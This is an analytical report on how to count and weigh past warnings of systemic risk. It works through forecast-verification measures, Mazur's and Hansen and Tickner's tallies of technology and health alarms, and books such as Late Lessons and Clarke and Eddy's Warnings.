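# How often prominent warnings of systemic risk prove right, and how to weigh a new one

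## What counts as a warning, a hit and a false alarm

Economists, engineers, epidemiologists and officials regularly say in public that a disaster is coming, such as a banking collapse, a pandemic or a technology that will injure people on a large scale. Some have been right, and others have led their listeners to worry and spend a good deal of money needlessly. A minister or regulator who hears such a statement from someone credible will want to know how often such people have been right before. Two people can count the same history honestly and reach opposite answers, because the result depends on which statements they treat as warnings, which cases they include and what they divide by.

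The warnings in this report concern systemic risk, the risk that a failure spreads through a whole system, such as the banking system, the power grid or a population. A bank failure that only costs shareholders their money is local, but it becomes systemic if other banks can then no longer pay their own debts. It is often hard to tell in advance which kind a failure will be. The IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which their staff wrote at the request of the G20 governments, concludes that identifying systemically important banks and markets takes a high degree of judgment and that the answer probably changes over time.

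In this report, a warning is a dated public statement by a named source that a specified serious harm is likely enough to call for action. Anonymous rumours and general remarks that the world has become fragile do not count.

The rate at which warnings come true is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a reference class, before one considers the details of the new case. The reference class is the set of past cases one chooses to compare with the new one. Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Annual inflation had exceeded 5 percent in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the previous 30, so the base rate for a year of high inflation was either about 20 percent or zero, depending on the period chosen. Beck traces the difficulty back to the logician John Venn, who wrote in 1876 that any event has indefinitely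 many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer past cases.

### The two-by-two table

In an invented example, a warner assesses 100 hazards, of which five go on to cause serious harm and 95 are harmless. The warner raises the alarm over 14 of them, four harmful and ten harmless.

| | Harm came | No harm came | Total |
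|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 4 (hits) | 10 (false alarms) | 14 |
| Did not warn | 1 (miss) | 85 (correct silences) | 86 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

A hit is a warning followed by the predicted harm within the stated time. A false alarm is a warning whose predicted harm did not occur and would not have occurred even without preventive action. A miss is a harmful event that no warning in the set preceded.

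| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of warnings that the harm followed | 4 in 14 (29%) |
| Sensitivity | Share of harmful events that a warning preceded | 4 in 5 (80%) |
| False-alarm ratio | Share of warnings that were false | 10 in 14 (71%) |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless cases in which the warner raised the alarm anyway | 10 in 95 (11%) |

A journalist who goes through this warner's 14 alarms will report that most warnings are wrong, while a commission of inquiry that starts from the five disasters will report that most disasters had a warning. Both are correct, because the journalist divides the four hits by 14 and the commission divides them by five. Much of the public quarrel over doomsayers and ignored prophets comes from this difference in totals.

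The last two measures have nearly the same name, and specialists mix them up. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier article in which the same meteorologists wrote "rate" for "ratio". It also reports that 10 of the 26 articles using these terms in American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The difference can be large, as in the example, where the ratio is 71 percent and the rate is 11 percent.

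Weather forecasters ran into these problems in the 1880s. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for the country east of the Rocky Mountains. According to Ebert and Milne (2022), *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, he forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed another 23 tornadoes and correctly forecast none 2,680 times, so he was right more than 96 percent of the time. Critics quickly noticed that never forecasting a tornado would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

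Overall accuracy is therefore a useless score for rare disasters, since someone who always says that nothing will happen scores well. Finley did have skill. Ebert and Milne calculate that he got about 15 times as many tornado forecasts right as expected by chance. They recommend subtracting the false-alarm rate from the sensitivity, which gives a score of zero to someone who never warns, 0.52 to Finley and 0.69 to the invented warner.

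Dividing sensitivity by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a warning comes when the danger is real than when it is not. Bayesian updating uses this ratio to revise a probability on new evidence. The ratio is about 7.6 for the invented warner and about 21 for Finley, so Finley's warnings were much more informative. Yet the two have almost identical false-alarm ratios, 71 and 72 percent, because tornadoes, at under 2 percent of cases, were rarer than the invented disasters.

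Even a good warning method produces many false alarms when the event is rare. In a medical example from Matthews (2025), about 0.5 percent of women who go for breast screening have cancer, and a test catches 85 percent of those cases and correctly clears 90 percent of the other women. On these figures only about 4 in 100 positive results are real, but that doesn't make the test worthless. Systemic disasters are also rare, so we should expect a high false-alarm ratio even from people who are good at predicting them. Forecasters also deliberately warn of rare and severe events more often than they occur, because a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives fog at airports as a case where such overforecasting may be justified.

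In practice, the table's cell for correct silences is nearly always empty. The 85 correct silences are hazards that somebody might have warned about, but nobody did, and nothing happened. No archive records them, and it is not clear what would count as one. Ebert and Milne discuss measures that don't need this cell, such as precision and sensitivity, but conclude that without it one can hardly tell whether a forecaster beat chance. The gap seldom matters for weather, since every day without a tornado is on record, but it matters a great deal for warnings of financial or technological catastrophe, because the false-alarm rate, and hence the likelihood ratio, can't be calculated without that cell.

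### Warnings that do not fit a cell

In November 2010, 23 academics, economists and money managers wrote to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, about the bank's plan to buy large quantities of bonds. *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, on the Manhattan Institute's site, warned that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" but gave no date or size. Four years later inflation was low and unemployment had fallen from 9.8 to 6.1 percent. Bloomberg reporters reached nine of the signers for *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014), and all who commented stood by the letter. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed to the word "risk" and added, "note the absence of a date." Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said that the clever thing is to "never give a number and a date." Jim Grant, who publishes a newsletter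 on interest rates, said the inflation had appeared on Wall Street rather than at the checkout counter.

Warnings are often too vague to score. In a class on forecasting at Edge (2015), Philip Tetlock described pundits who sound bold but specify no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, had the same problem when he looked for old forecasts to score. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 is not, because it is unclear what "reliable" meant. Anyone counting warnings must either leave out the vague ones or set a deadline and a threshold for them by a rule that applies to every case. The rule will be somewhat arbitrary, but it is better than asking the warner what they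 meant.

Inflation did surge a decade after the 2010 letter, but it followed a pandemic that none of the signers had mentioned. Beck thinks the pandemic broke the old pattern. A warning like this is right for the wrong reason, because the harm came by a different route from the one the warner described. The example may not be a pure one, since the Federal Reserve also bought bonds on a huge scale in 2020, though those were different purchases in different circumstances. Such warnings need their own category. Scoring them as hits credits the warner with an understanding that events did not confirm, and we would be relying on that understanding the next time.

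Averted harm, which did not come because people acted on the warning, is harder to classify. The predicted harm is absent, as it is after a false alarm, and the two cases differ only in what would have happened if everyone had ignored the warning, which nobody saw. Acid rain shows how far readings can diverge. In the 1990s the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky counted it among the exaggerated scares. Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency. They rely on a 1996 US government assessment, which found damage to sensitive high-altitude forests in the eastern states and the possibility of more if the pollution did not fall. So part of the harm had already come, and any wider damage that the emission controls prevented counts as averted. The category is easy to abuse, because anyone whose prediction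 failed can claim that the warning prevented the harm. Counting a harm as averted therefore requires evidence that the danger was real and that the response was big enough and early enough to have stopped it.

Some warnings remain undecided. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and concluded that for about a third of them "the jury is still out". They accept a false alarm only if the authorities took regulatory action and there is later at least "high confidence" in the evidence of no harm, which means 67 percent or more on the scale they borrow from climate science. Mobile phones did not meet this standard when Hansen and Tickner wrote, because the studies covering more than ten years of use were few and gave mixed results. The rule has a good reason, since people do mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. But it also reduces the number of false alarms,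 and it excludes alarms that no regulator acted on, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, which is a false alarm by the definition above. Other warnings are undecided because their time is not up. Muehlhauser notes that Tetlock collected expert forecasts reaching up to 25 years ahead, and only a few of the ten-year ones had reached their target dates by the time he published his results in 2005.

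Some warners say that the disaster is unlikely. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* is a short story about villagers who stop listening to a boy because no wolf came on the earlier nights, and who then get eaten. A warning of a 5 percent chance should come to nothing 19 times out of 20, so one quiet night is almost no evidence against the boy. Even after 20 such warnings, if the nights are independent and he is exactly right about the odds, there is a 36 percent chance that no wolf has come yet, and it takes 59 quiet nights to push that below 5 percent. His warnings on quiet nights still count as false alarms by the definition above, so it is fairer to score all his warnings together, against the probability he stated. But few warners state one. A forecaster who is right half the time is doing well if he claimed 50 percent confidence and badly if he claimed 90, but in the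 long-range forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, confidence was mostly absent or expressed in words such as "possibly".

The story's moral wrongly lists H1N1 flu among the threats that did not become global pandemics. The World Health Organization declared H1N1 a pandemic in 2009, though it was milder than many had feared. Whether people's warnings about it count as hits depends on how bad they had said it would be.

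### Choosing the cases first

These counts assume a fair set of cases, and most people arguing about warnings don't start with one. Muehlhauser observes that writers list a few old forecasts that look prescient if they think long-range forecasting works, or a few that failed badly if they think it hopeless. Even people who are trying to be honest remember cases selectively. If they remember all four of the invented warner's hits but forget half the false alarms, precision appears to be 4 in 9 instead of 4 in 14.

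Starting from disasters produces a different distortion. Suppose ten pundits know nothing and each flags 20 of the 100 hazards at random. On average, 89 of the hazards will have at least one warning on file. After each disaster an investigator will very probably find somebody who warned of it, but that is no evidence of foresight, because the hazards that proved harmless were just as likely to be flagged. Professor Meyer, whose project on warnings of war features in King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*, had a similar suspicion. Scholars kept saying that leaders had ignored good and timely warnings before wars. He wondered whether the literature exaggerated the quality of those warnings and underrated how hard it had been to know whom to believe. Hindsight bias, which psychologists have found in experiments, adds to the distortion, because people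 who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was.

The remedy is to choose the cases, and the rules for sorting them, before looking at how they turned out. When the outcomes are already well known, the nearest substitute is to select cases by a rule that ignores outcomes, such as taking every warning in a given archive between two dates. The available evidence varies widely in how well it meets this standard. It includes tallies of old alarms about technology, disasters traced back to earlier warnings, lists of prominent warnings, statistical signals of banking crises, official risk registers, the later records of people who correctly predicted a crisis, and experiments on how people respond to alarms. Warnings about AI count as undecided for now.

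## Two counts of past technology alarms, and why they disagree

At least twice, researchers have reviewed past alarms about technology, health and the environment to judge which were sound. The sociologist Allan Mazur judged 31 health warnings and found 13 of them false (42 percent). Steffen Foss Hansen and his colleagues judged 88 alarms already denounced as false and agreed in only four cases (under 5 percent). One would expect Hansen's share to be the higher one, since a list of suspected false alarms should contain proportionally more false alarms than a general list.

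### Mazur's 31 health warnings

Mazur (2010), in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, first published in 2004, asked whether some feature of a new warning shows from the start if it deserves belief. He needed warnings old enough for science to have reached a view on them, and he found them in Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977). Lawless and his team wrote more than 40 case studies of public alarm, covering the events that raised the alarm, the people involved and how governments or companies responded. They meant the cases as a representative sample of the technical concerns then in the news. They also chose them before anyone knew the outcome of many of them, which makes the collection a much better starting point than a list drawn up from memory afterwards.

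Mazur dropped the cases that were not warnings about human health, such as a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine and an outbreak of Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. The remaining 31 date from 1948 to 1971. They include thalidomide (a sedative that caused birth defects), asbestos, DDT, the contraceptive pill and mercury in tuna, but also radiation from faulty television sets, injuries on synthetic turf and a nuclear test on Amchitka Island in Alaska.

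For each case, Mazur asked whether the warning had proved true, given what was known 30 to 50 years later, not whether it was wise at the time. He relied on the scientific and government literature and on interviews rather than weighing the toxicology himself, and he generally accepted the position of authoritative bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences. He did not count a case as undecided just because some experts dissented, since almost any of the warnings has an expert somewhere who will defend it. Some competent scientists still object to adding fluoride to drinking water, for example, but most hold that it is harmless and reduces tooth decay.

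In a few cases the evidence was inconclusive, so Mazur followed regulators. For example, half a century after the first warnings about X-rays, nobody knew whether very low doses do any harm. But almost all regulators agree that people should avoid X-rays unless the benefits outweigh the risk, so he counted the early warnings as valid. He reached a verdict on all 31 cases.

He then tested four guesses about what true warnings look like early on. He expected them to reach reporters from reputable scientists working in the ordinary way, meaning people with a PhD or a medical degree who work at recognised institutions and publish in recognised journals. He expected false alarms to come more often from people with a grudge against the product's maker, to get more media hype, and to be what he calls derivative warnings, which draw on a social issue that is already popular. Two of his cases show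 the contrast he expected. The scientists who raised the alarm over the X-ray machines that shoe shops used to measure customers' feet had nothing against shoe manufacturers, and they had well-accepted evidence that high doses of radiation cause cancer. The alarm over fluoridation began with politically active laypeople in Wisconsin who objected to "rat poison" in the water, and its leading campaigners distrusted big government and especially the aluminium industry.

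*True Warnings and False Alarms*, J. W. Anderson's review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, reports that Mazur found 18 of the 31 warnings valid and 13 not. The institute that publishes the magazine also published the book through its press. Two of the guesses held up. Warnings proved true more often when the news came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government agent or a citizens' advocacy group. They were also more often true when no other health scares were already in the news. Neither hype nor the amount of coverage helped distinguish true warnings from false ones. Anderson gives no result for the guess about grudges.

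### How much 31 cases can show

The hallmarks are potentially more useful than the overall tally, because one can estimate how much more common a feature is in true warnings than in false ones (its likelihood ratio) without knowing how many hazards nobody warned about. But 31 cases are too few to estimate these ratios precisely. Suppose, hypothetically, that 12 of the 18 true warnings and five of the 13 false ones came from recognised science. A warning from such a source would then have a 71 percent chance of being true, against 58 percent for the whole set. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 12 percent of the time. If Mazur had wrongly classed two of those 12 warnings as true, the figures would fall to 59 and 52 percent, and the hallmark would be of little use.

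The overall share of false alarms is also uncertain. If Lawless's cases were a random sample of the health warnings that made the news, 13 false alarms out of 31 would be consistent with a true share between about 26 and 59 percent.

Mazur's method also favours his result. He classed a source as reputable if it belonged to established science, then relied mostly on established science to judge which warnings were right. If the orthodox view of a hazard is mistaken, a citizens' group that got it right is counted as a false alarm. He also coded the cases alone, already knowing the outcomes, which may have influenced which sources he considered reputable or which coverage he considered hyped. Nearly all work of this kind has this weakness, and a second coder who did not know the outcomes would have helped.

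Some of the 31 alarms came after the harm, so they were not really warnings. In 1948 a smog in Donora, Pennsylvania, killed about 20 people, and in 1968 thousands of sheep died near the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah after the army tested nerve gas there. An alarm about something that has already happened is very likely to be right. If both alarms are among Mazur's 18 true warnings, as seems likely, leaving them out raises the false share from 42 to 45 percent.

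DDT fits the pattern worst. Anderson considers the claim that the pesticide caused cancer in people and harmed a wide range of wildlife arguably the most important of the 31 for the modern environmental movement. Rachel Carson made the claim famous in *Silent Spring* (1962). She was a skilled writer with some scientific training, but she did not work as a researcher at a scientific institution, and Mazur describes her as writing as a citizen. Her warning was not isolated either, because her readers still remembered the thalidomide affair and a scare over weedkiller on cranberries. By both hallmarks, an official in 1962 should have discounted her warning. Yet the harm to birds is now well established, although the evidence on human cancer is weaker. The coding is debatable, because Carson drew heavily on other scientists' published studies, and a coder who looked one step further back could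 have classed her source as normal research. The case also combines at least two claims of different strength under a single verdict.

Almost all the cases were American controversies, and most concerned a product or local pollution. Few resemble a banking collapse or a pandemic. The test on Amchitka comes closest to a warning of sudden catastrophe, since opponents feared the explosion would set off an earthquake and a tsunami, but it did not. Anyone who applies the 42 percent to systemic risk is assuming that people warn about it about as carefully as they warn about food dyes and detergents, and the study has no evidence on that.

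### The 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act on a serious threat without waiting for scientific certainty, say that it leads them to regulate harmless things. When the European Environment Agency prepared its 2001 volume of ignored warnings, the editors invited industry representatives to send in examples of needless precaution, but no suitable one emerged. So Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tested the complaint by looking for examples themselves. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), they searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 alarms that somebody had called false. Hansen and Tickner's 2013 chapter for the Agency retells the study and lists a verdict for every case.

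Four books account for 51 of the 88 cases, and critics of regulation wrote three of the books. Hansen and Tickner cite *Facts Versus Fears* (1998), by Lieberman and Kwon of the American Council on Science and Health, for 28 cases, and *Junk Science Judo* (2001), which Steven Milloy published with the libertarian Cato Institute, for 15. They cite Wildavsky's 1995 book, which dismissed acid rain, and Mazur's book for seven each, with some overlap among the four. Wildavsky's seven include global warming and DDT, and Hansen and Tickner class five of them as real risks and none as a false alarm. They also class none of Milloy's cases as false alarms, and only two of Lieberman and Kwon's.

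They count an alarm as false, or in their words a regulatory false positive, only if regulators acted on it and strong evidence of no harm later emerged. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count as action, but deciding to study a risk further or putting a chemical on a list of concern does not. They looked for evidence first in reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then in those by national agencies, and only then in journal articles. They usually did not count an alarm as false when the expert bodies disagreed. This is a demanding test, because scientists seldom show that something is safe. By the time of the chapter, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people.

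Adding up their list gives the following totals.

| Verdict | Cases | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided ("the jury is still out") | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or experts dispute it | Mobile phones, breast implants |
| Real risk | 28 | There is a hazard and people or wildlife are exposed to it | Acid rain, radon in houses |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised the alarm but no regulator acted | MMR vaccine, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
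| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at one danger and left out others | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Action against one risk can create another | Nitrites in meat |
| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted and there was no such risk | Swine flu, saccharin |

Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, summarise the study as finding that all but four cases were real risks or undecided. This overlooks the 24 cases in the three intermediate categories.

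Those 24 are an odd mixture. Nitrites, which manufacturers use to cure bacon, react in the body to form substances that cause cancer, and in the late 1970s American officials considered a ban. But nitrites also prevent botulism, so the Department of Agriculture instead lowered the permitted level and made producers add a form of vitamin C that blocks the reaction. The residue in cured meat later fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Hansen and Tickner call this smart management, which seems right. Their handling of nuclear power is less convincing. Critics had argued that fear of accidents stopped the building of American reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Hansen and Tickner answer that the critics forgot radioactive waste and the high cost of nuclear electricity. Waste is a fair point, but the alleged false alarm was not about cost.

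The alarms that regulators did not act on matter most for the count. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. A series of much larger studies found no link, and in 2004 ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for the interpretation. By then, many British parents had decided against the vaccine. Health agencies kept recommending it, so the alarm falls outside Hansen and Tickner's rule. The rule suits their question, which was whether regulators overreact, but it is of little use for estimating how often alarms are wrong. It also leaves out the harm a false alarm can do when people act on it without the government's involvement.

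### How the four errors arose

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. It also fitted several theories of the time about flu. New strains tended to appear late in one season and return as an epidemic in the next, and virulent ones seemed to come back after 60 or 70 years. Epidemics also seemed to arrive every eleven years, with the latest in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so officials thought another plausible in 1977. (Eleven years on from 1968 is actually 1979.)

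One adviser to the Center for Disease Control suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. By some accounts, the Center's director, David Sencer, and a few others discussed this only during a break, and thought that distribution would take too long if they waited. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it," he said later. British researchers had meanwhile infected six volunteers with the virus. Four developed minor symptoms and none had anything worse, and the researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The scientists running the programme knew of this result but went ahead.

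About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when the Center suspended the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. It affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. No epidemic occurred. Federal, state and local agencies had spent more than $124 million, and compensation and lawsuits probably cost about another $100 million.

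Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what people knew, and rough arithmetic supports them. The 1968 pandemic cost the United States $3.9 billion. A $135 million programme that prevented half of such a loss would pay for itself if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 percent, leaving aside injuries from the vaccine. Officials erred more in how they handled the programme, by passing over the option of storing the vaccine and overstating how much scientists agreed.

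The saccharin error was simpler. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on food containing the sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. That finding was correct, but the mechanism seems not to matter in humans. No one could have known this at the time, and some scientists still dispute it.

The United States approved food irradiation, which kills insects and bacteria with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams, for canned bacon in 1963. The authorities withdrew the approval in 1968 after studies in which animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The withdrawal was reasonable, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then erred by giving no new approvals in the following years while evidence of safety built up. The World Health Organization judged the process safe in 1981 at doses up to a set limit. The FDA reviewed more than 400 animal studies from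 the period up to 1982 and found only five that met 1980 standards and could support a finding of safety by themselves. In 1983 it approved irradiation of spices. Hansen and Tickner accept that the delay was an error only with respect to consumers' health, because they found no comparable evidence of safety for workers in the plants.

Corn leaf blight is the least known of the four. The fungus badly damaged the American corn crop in 1970, and the Department of Agriculture expected it to return the next year, so it had farmers plant more corn to make up for the losses. The department was right that the blight would return, but the damage was far smaller than it forecast, probably because the weather changed.

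Mazur's hallmarks would have done little to catch these errors. Saccharin and irradiation became suspect through animal experiments, which are normal scientific research, and the flu and corn alarms came from government specialists with recent or terrible precedents in mind. In each case people extended a real observation too far. They went from rats to people with saccharin, from one army camp to a country with flu, from one year's harvest to the next with corn, and from a few early studies to a decade or more of caution with irradiation. Hansen and Tickner see few parallels among the four, and it would be unwise to build a theory on so few cases.

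### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought the test an excellent idea but objected to how Hansen and his colleagues carried it out. He accused them of labelling many highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had shown any actual or potential harm. He said they called a risk real because a company had contaminated its own product, because scientists knew of no safe level of exposure, or because children were assumed to swallow soil containing dioxin. He also said they treated officials' deliberately pessimistic estimates as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes. Such reasoning can classify a nonexistent risk as real, so it is unsurprising that they found so few false alarms.

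The contaminated product is presumably Perrier, the bottled water in which inspectors found traces of benzene in 1990. Benzene causes cancer and people drank the water, so the case meets Hansen and Tickner's rule for a real risk, which requires only a hazard and exposure to it. Whether such small traces would have harmed anybody is a separate question. The main disagreement seems to be that Hansen and his colleagues ask whether an alarm had any basis, while Cox wants evidence of harm before he will call a risk real. Hansen and Tickner also list monosodium glutamate among the 28 real risks, which tends to support Cox, since food regulators in many countries consider this flavour enhancer safe in ordinary amounts.

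Hansen and his colleagues answered Cox in the same issue of the journal, and Hansen and Tickner return to the dispute in the 2013 chapter. They concede that other researchers might sort the 88 cases slightly differently, and that whether a risk is unacceptable is partly a policy judgement. But they believe that their classification is transparent enough for others to repeat, and that with so many cases their main finding would still hold.

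Counting many cases does not correct for a rule that is biased in the same direction each time. The chapter also gives only a one-line verdict for most cases, and the reasoning is in Hansen's 2004 master's thesis.

### From 5 percent towards 42

Much of the difference between the two counts comes from what each treats as a false alarm. Mazur gave a verdict on every case, whereas Hansen and Tickner left 32 of their 88 cases undecided but still included them in the total. Excluding those 32, and then the 11 alarms on which no regulator acted, raises their share of false alarms only slightly. Counting the 11 as false alarms instead, with the 32 still excluded, raises it much more.

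| Rule | False | Cases counted | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's own count | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Without the undecided cases | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Without the unregulated alarms as well | 4 | 45 | 9% |
| Unregulated alarms back in, all counted as false | 15 | 56 | 27% |
| The same, without the "too narrow" and trade-off cases | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| Mazur's count | 13 | 31 | 42% |

The 27 percent is an upper limit, because not all 11 unregulated alarms were unfounded. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. If only three of the 11 count as false, the ones Hansen and Tickner describe as examples (the MMR vaccine, fluoridated water, and coffee and pancreatic cancer), the figure falls to seven in 56, or 13 percent. The 35 percent excludes 13 cases whose labels leave unclear whether the original alarm was sound. It would rise to Mazur's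 42 percent if Cox were right about only three of the 28 real risks.

The rest of the gap comes from different verdicts on the same hazards. Eleven of Mazur's subjects, including DDT and the artificial sweetener cyclamate, are also among the 88, and Hansen and Tickner call none of the 11 a false alarm. The 1959 cranberry scare was a false alarm according to Anderson's account of Mazur's book, but Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided. Mazur also writes that silicone breast implants do not cause degenerative disease and that power lines are probably not causing a significant increase in leukaemia, but Hansen and Tickner leave implants and electromagnetic fields undecided. The verdicts differ because Mazur accepts what most experts think, while Hansen and Tickner wait for something closer to proof of safety.

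The undecided cases shouldn't all be counted as false alarms, though. One is the link between mad cow disease and its human form, variant CJD. Variant CJD has killed more than 170 people in Britain, and scientists now generally attribute it to infected beef.

The two shares would measure different things even if both counts used identical rules. Lawless collected alarms because they were in the news, so the false share among them is a rough estimate of the false-alarm ratio for newsworthy health warnings. The 88 are on their list because a critic had called them false, so the share that really were false measures how often the critics were right, under a strict test. It is almost no guide to warnings in general, because a warning that nobody ever disputed could not get onto the list.

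Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives (real hazards that regulators failed to act on). Their study did not count false negatives, relying instead on the Agency's collections of ignored warnings, which can't show how common such cases are. They also suggest that needless regulation might be rare because courts, cost-benefit rules and slow procedures stop agencies from acting on weak evidence. If so, many false alarms never lead to regulation, and public alarms would be wrong considerably more often than the regulations that follow.

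## Disasters traced back to the warnings that preceded them

Mazur and Hansen started with alarms and asked which had been right. Official inquiries and most popular books about ignored warnings instead start with a disaster and search earlier letters and memos for somebody who saw it coming. Richard Clarke, who ran counter-terrorism at the White House before the attacks of September 2001, explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that he came to the subject after noticing how often an investigation turns up an expert nobody had listened to. He wondered whether society could find such people in time.

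Tracing disasters back to earlier warnings finds only hits, meaning warnings that were followed by a disaster. Because this method finds no false alarms, it can't be used to estimate precision, the share of warnings that prove right. It usually also can't be used to estimate sensitivity, the share of disasters that someone warned about, because it leaves out the disasters that nobody foresaw.

### Fourteen hazards and no opposite cases

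In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust contained sharp, glass-like particles and injured the workers who breathed it. The government decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain. Her report opens the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which contains 14 case studies on subjects including radiation, benzene, mad cow disease and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came, what the authorities then did or failed to do, what resulted, and what others could learn from it.

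The first of these questions depends on hindsight. In 1898 inspectors and doctors presumably complained about many kinds of dust, and Deane's remark stands out because we know what asbestos did. The editors wanted conclusions in "the spirit of the times", but they chose hazards whose effects were well known by 2001. Many of the authors, as the editors openly say, had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it, and Peter Infante had carried out the first study to follow a group of workers exposed to benzene. Participants know the documents best, but they are not ideal judges of how strong the evidence looked to their opponents.

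The editors describe all 14 cases as false negatives. This fits asbestos better than it fits the growth hormones given to cattle. The European Community banned those hormones in the 1980s, while American regulators still consider the approved ones safe, so it is debatable whether the warning was right and whether it was ignored.

The editors asked industry for cases of the opposite kind, without success. Some people recommended *Facts Versus Fears*, which later supplied many of Hansen's 88 cases, and the editors offered to print its strongest half dozen. After a closer look, the people who had recommended the book decided its cases were not robust enough to accept the offer. Others suggested the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the millennium bug, but neither became a chapter.

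This is some evidence that the best-known complaints of overreaction were weak, since industry had strong reason to substantiate them. But the editors recruited specialists to write about the ignored warnings and relied on outsiders to supply the false alarms. Hansen and his colleagues searched for false alarms themselves and found four, even under their strict rule.

### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

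Clarke and R. P. Eddy applied the same method to security and finance in *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017). Cassandra, in Greek myth, could foresee disasters but could not make anyone believe her. A review in Shelf Awareness (2017) counts seven case studies of accurate warnings: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, the rise of Islamic State, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, a coal-mine disaster and the financial crisis of 2008. The NDU Press review (2017) remarks that most readers will know the events but not the people who predicted them. The second half of the book presents people whose warnings had not yet been proved right or wrong, on subjects such as asteroids, pandemics, rising seas and artificial intelligence.

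Clarke and Eddy use the seven cases to derive a checklist of four groups of features, which they call the Cassandra coefficient. In a video for Big Think, Clarke says that the checklist can begin to show "who's right and who's Chicken Little." Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who invests for a living, lists 24 features. The table separates the features an observer could check at the time from those that are hard to judge until the outcome is known.

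| Group | Open to checking at the time | Hard to judge at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Nothing like it has happened before; the harm is too big to take in; it sounds outlandish; a response is available | The experts' consensus is erroneous; the danger is obvious but nobody sees it |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible; they have another agenda; they can't follow the technical argument; the remedy offends their ideology | They lack courage; they settle for a half-measure; they fail to notice the unusual |
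| The person warning | Is a proven technical expert; relies on data; asks questions; feels personally responsible; has an off-putting personality | Thinks differently from colleagues; is highly anxious |
| The critics | They have a personal or professional stake; they reject the warning without being experts | They are too cautious as scientists; they wrongly say that now is not the time |

Several features in the last column apply only if the warning is true. Before the event, officials can see that the experts agree, but not that their agreement is "erroneous". Scientific caution delays belief in real dangers but also protects people from imaginary ones, and officials cannot tell which it is doing until the outcome is known.

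Many of the others can be checked, but they predict whether people will believe a warning, not whether it is right. Clarke tells Big Think that officials in Washington thought Robert Ford, a former American ambassador to Syria, was exaggerating about Islamic State because nothing like it had happened before. He also says that people giggle when he asks about an asteroid destroying a city. These may be good explanations of why officials ignore sound warnings. But most things that have never happened and sound absurd don't end up happening, so the same officials would have correctly dismissed a crank for the same reasons.

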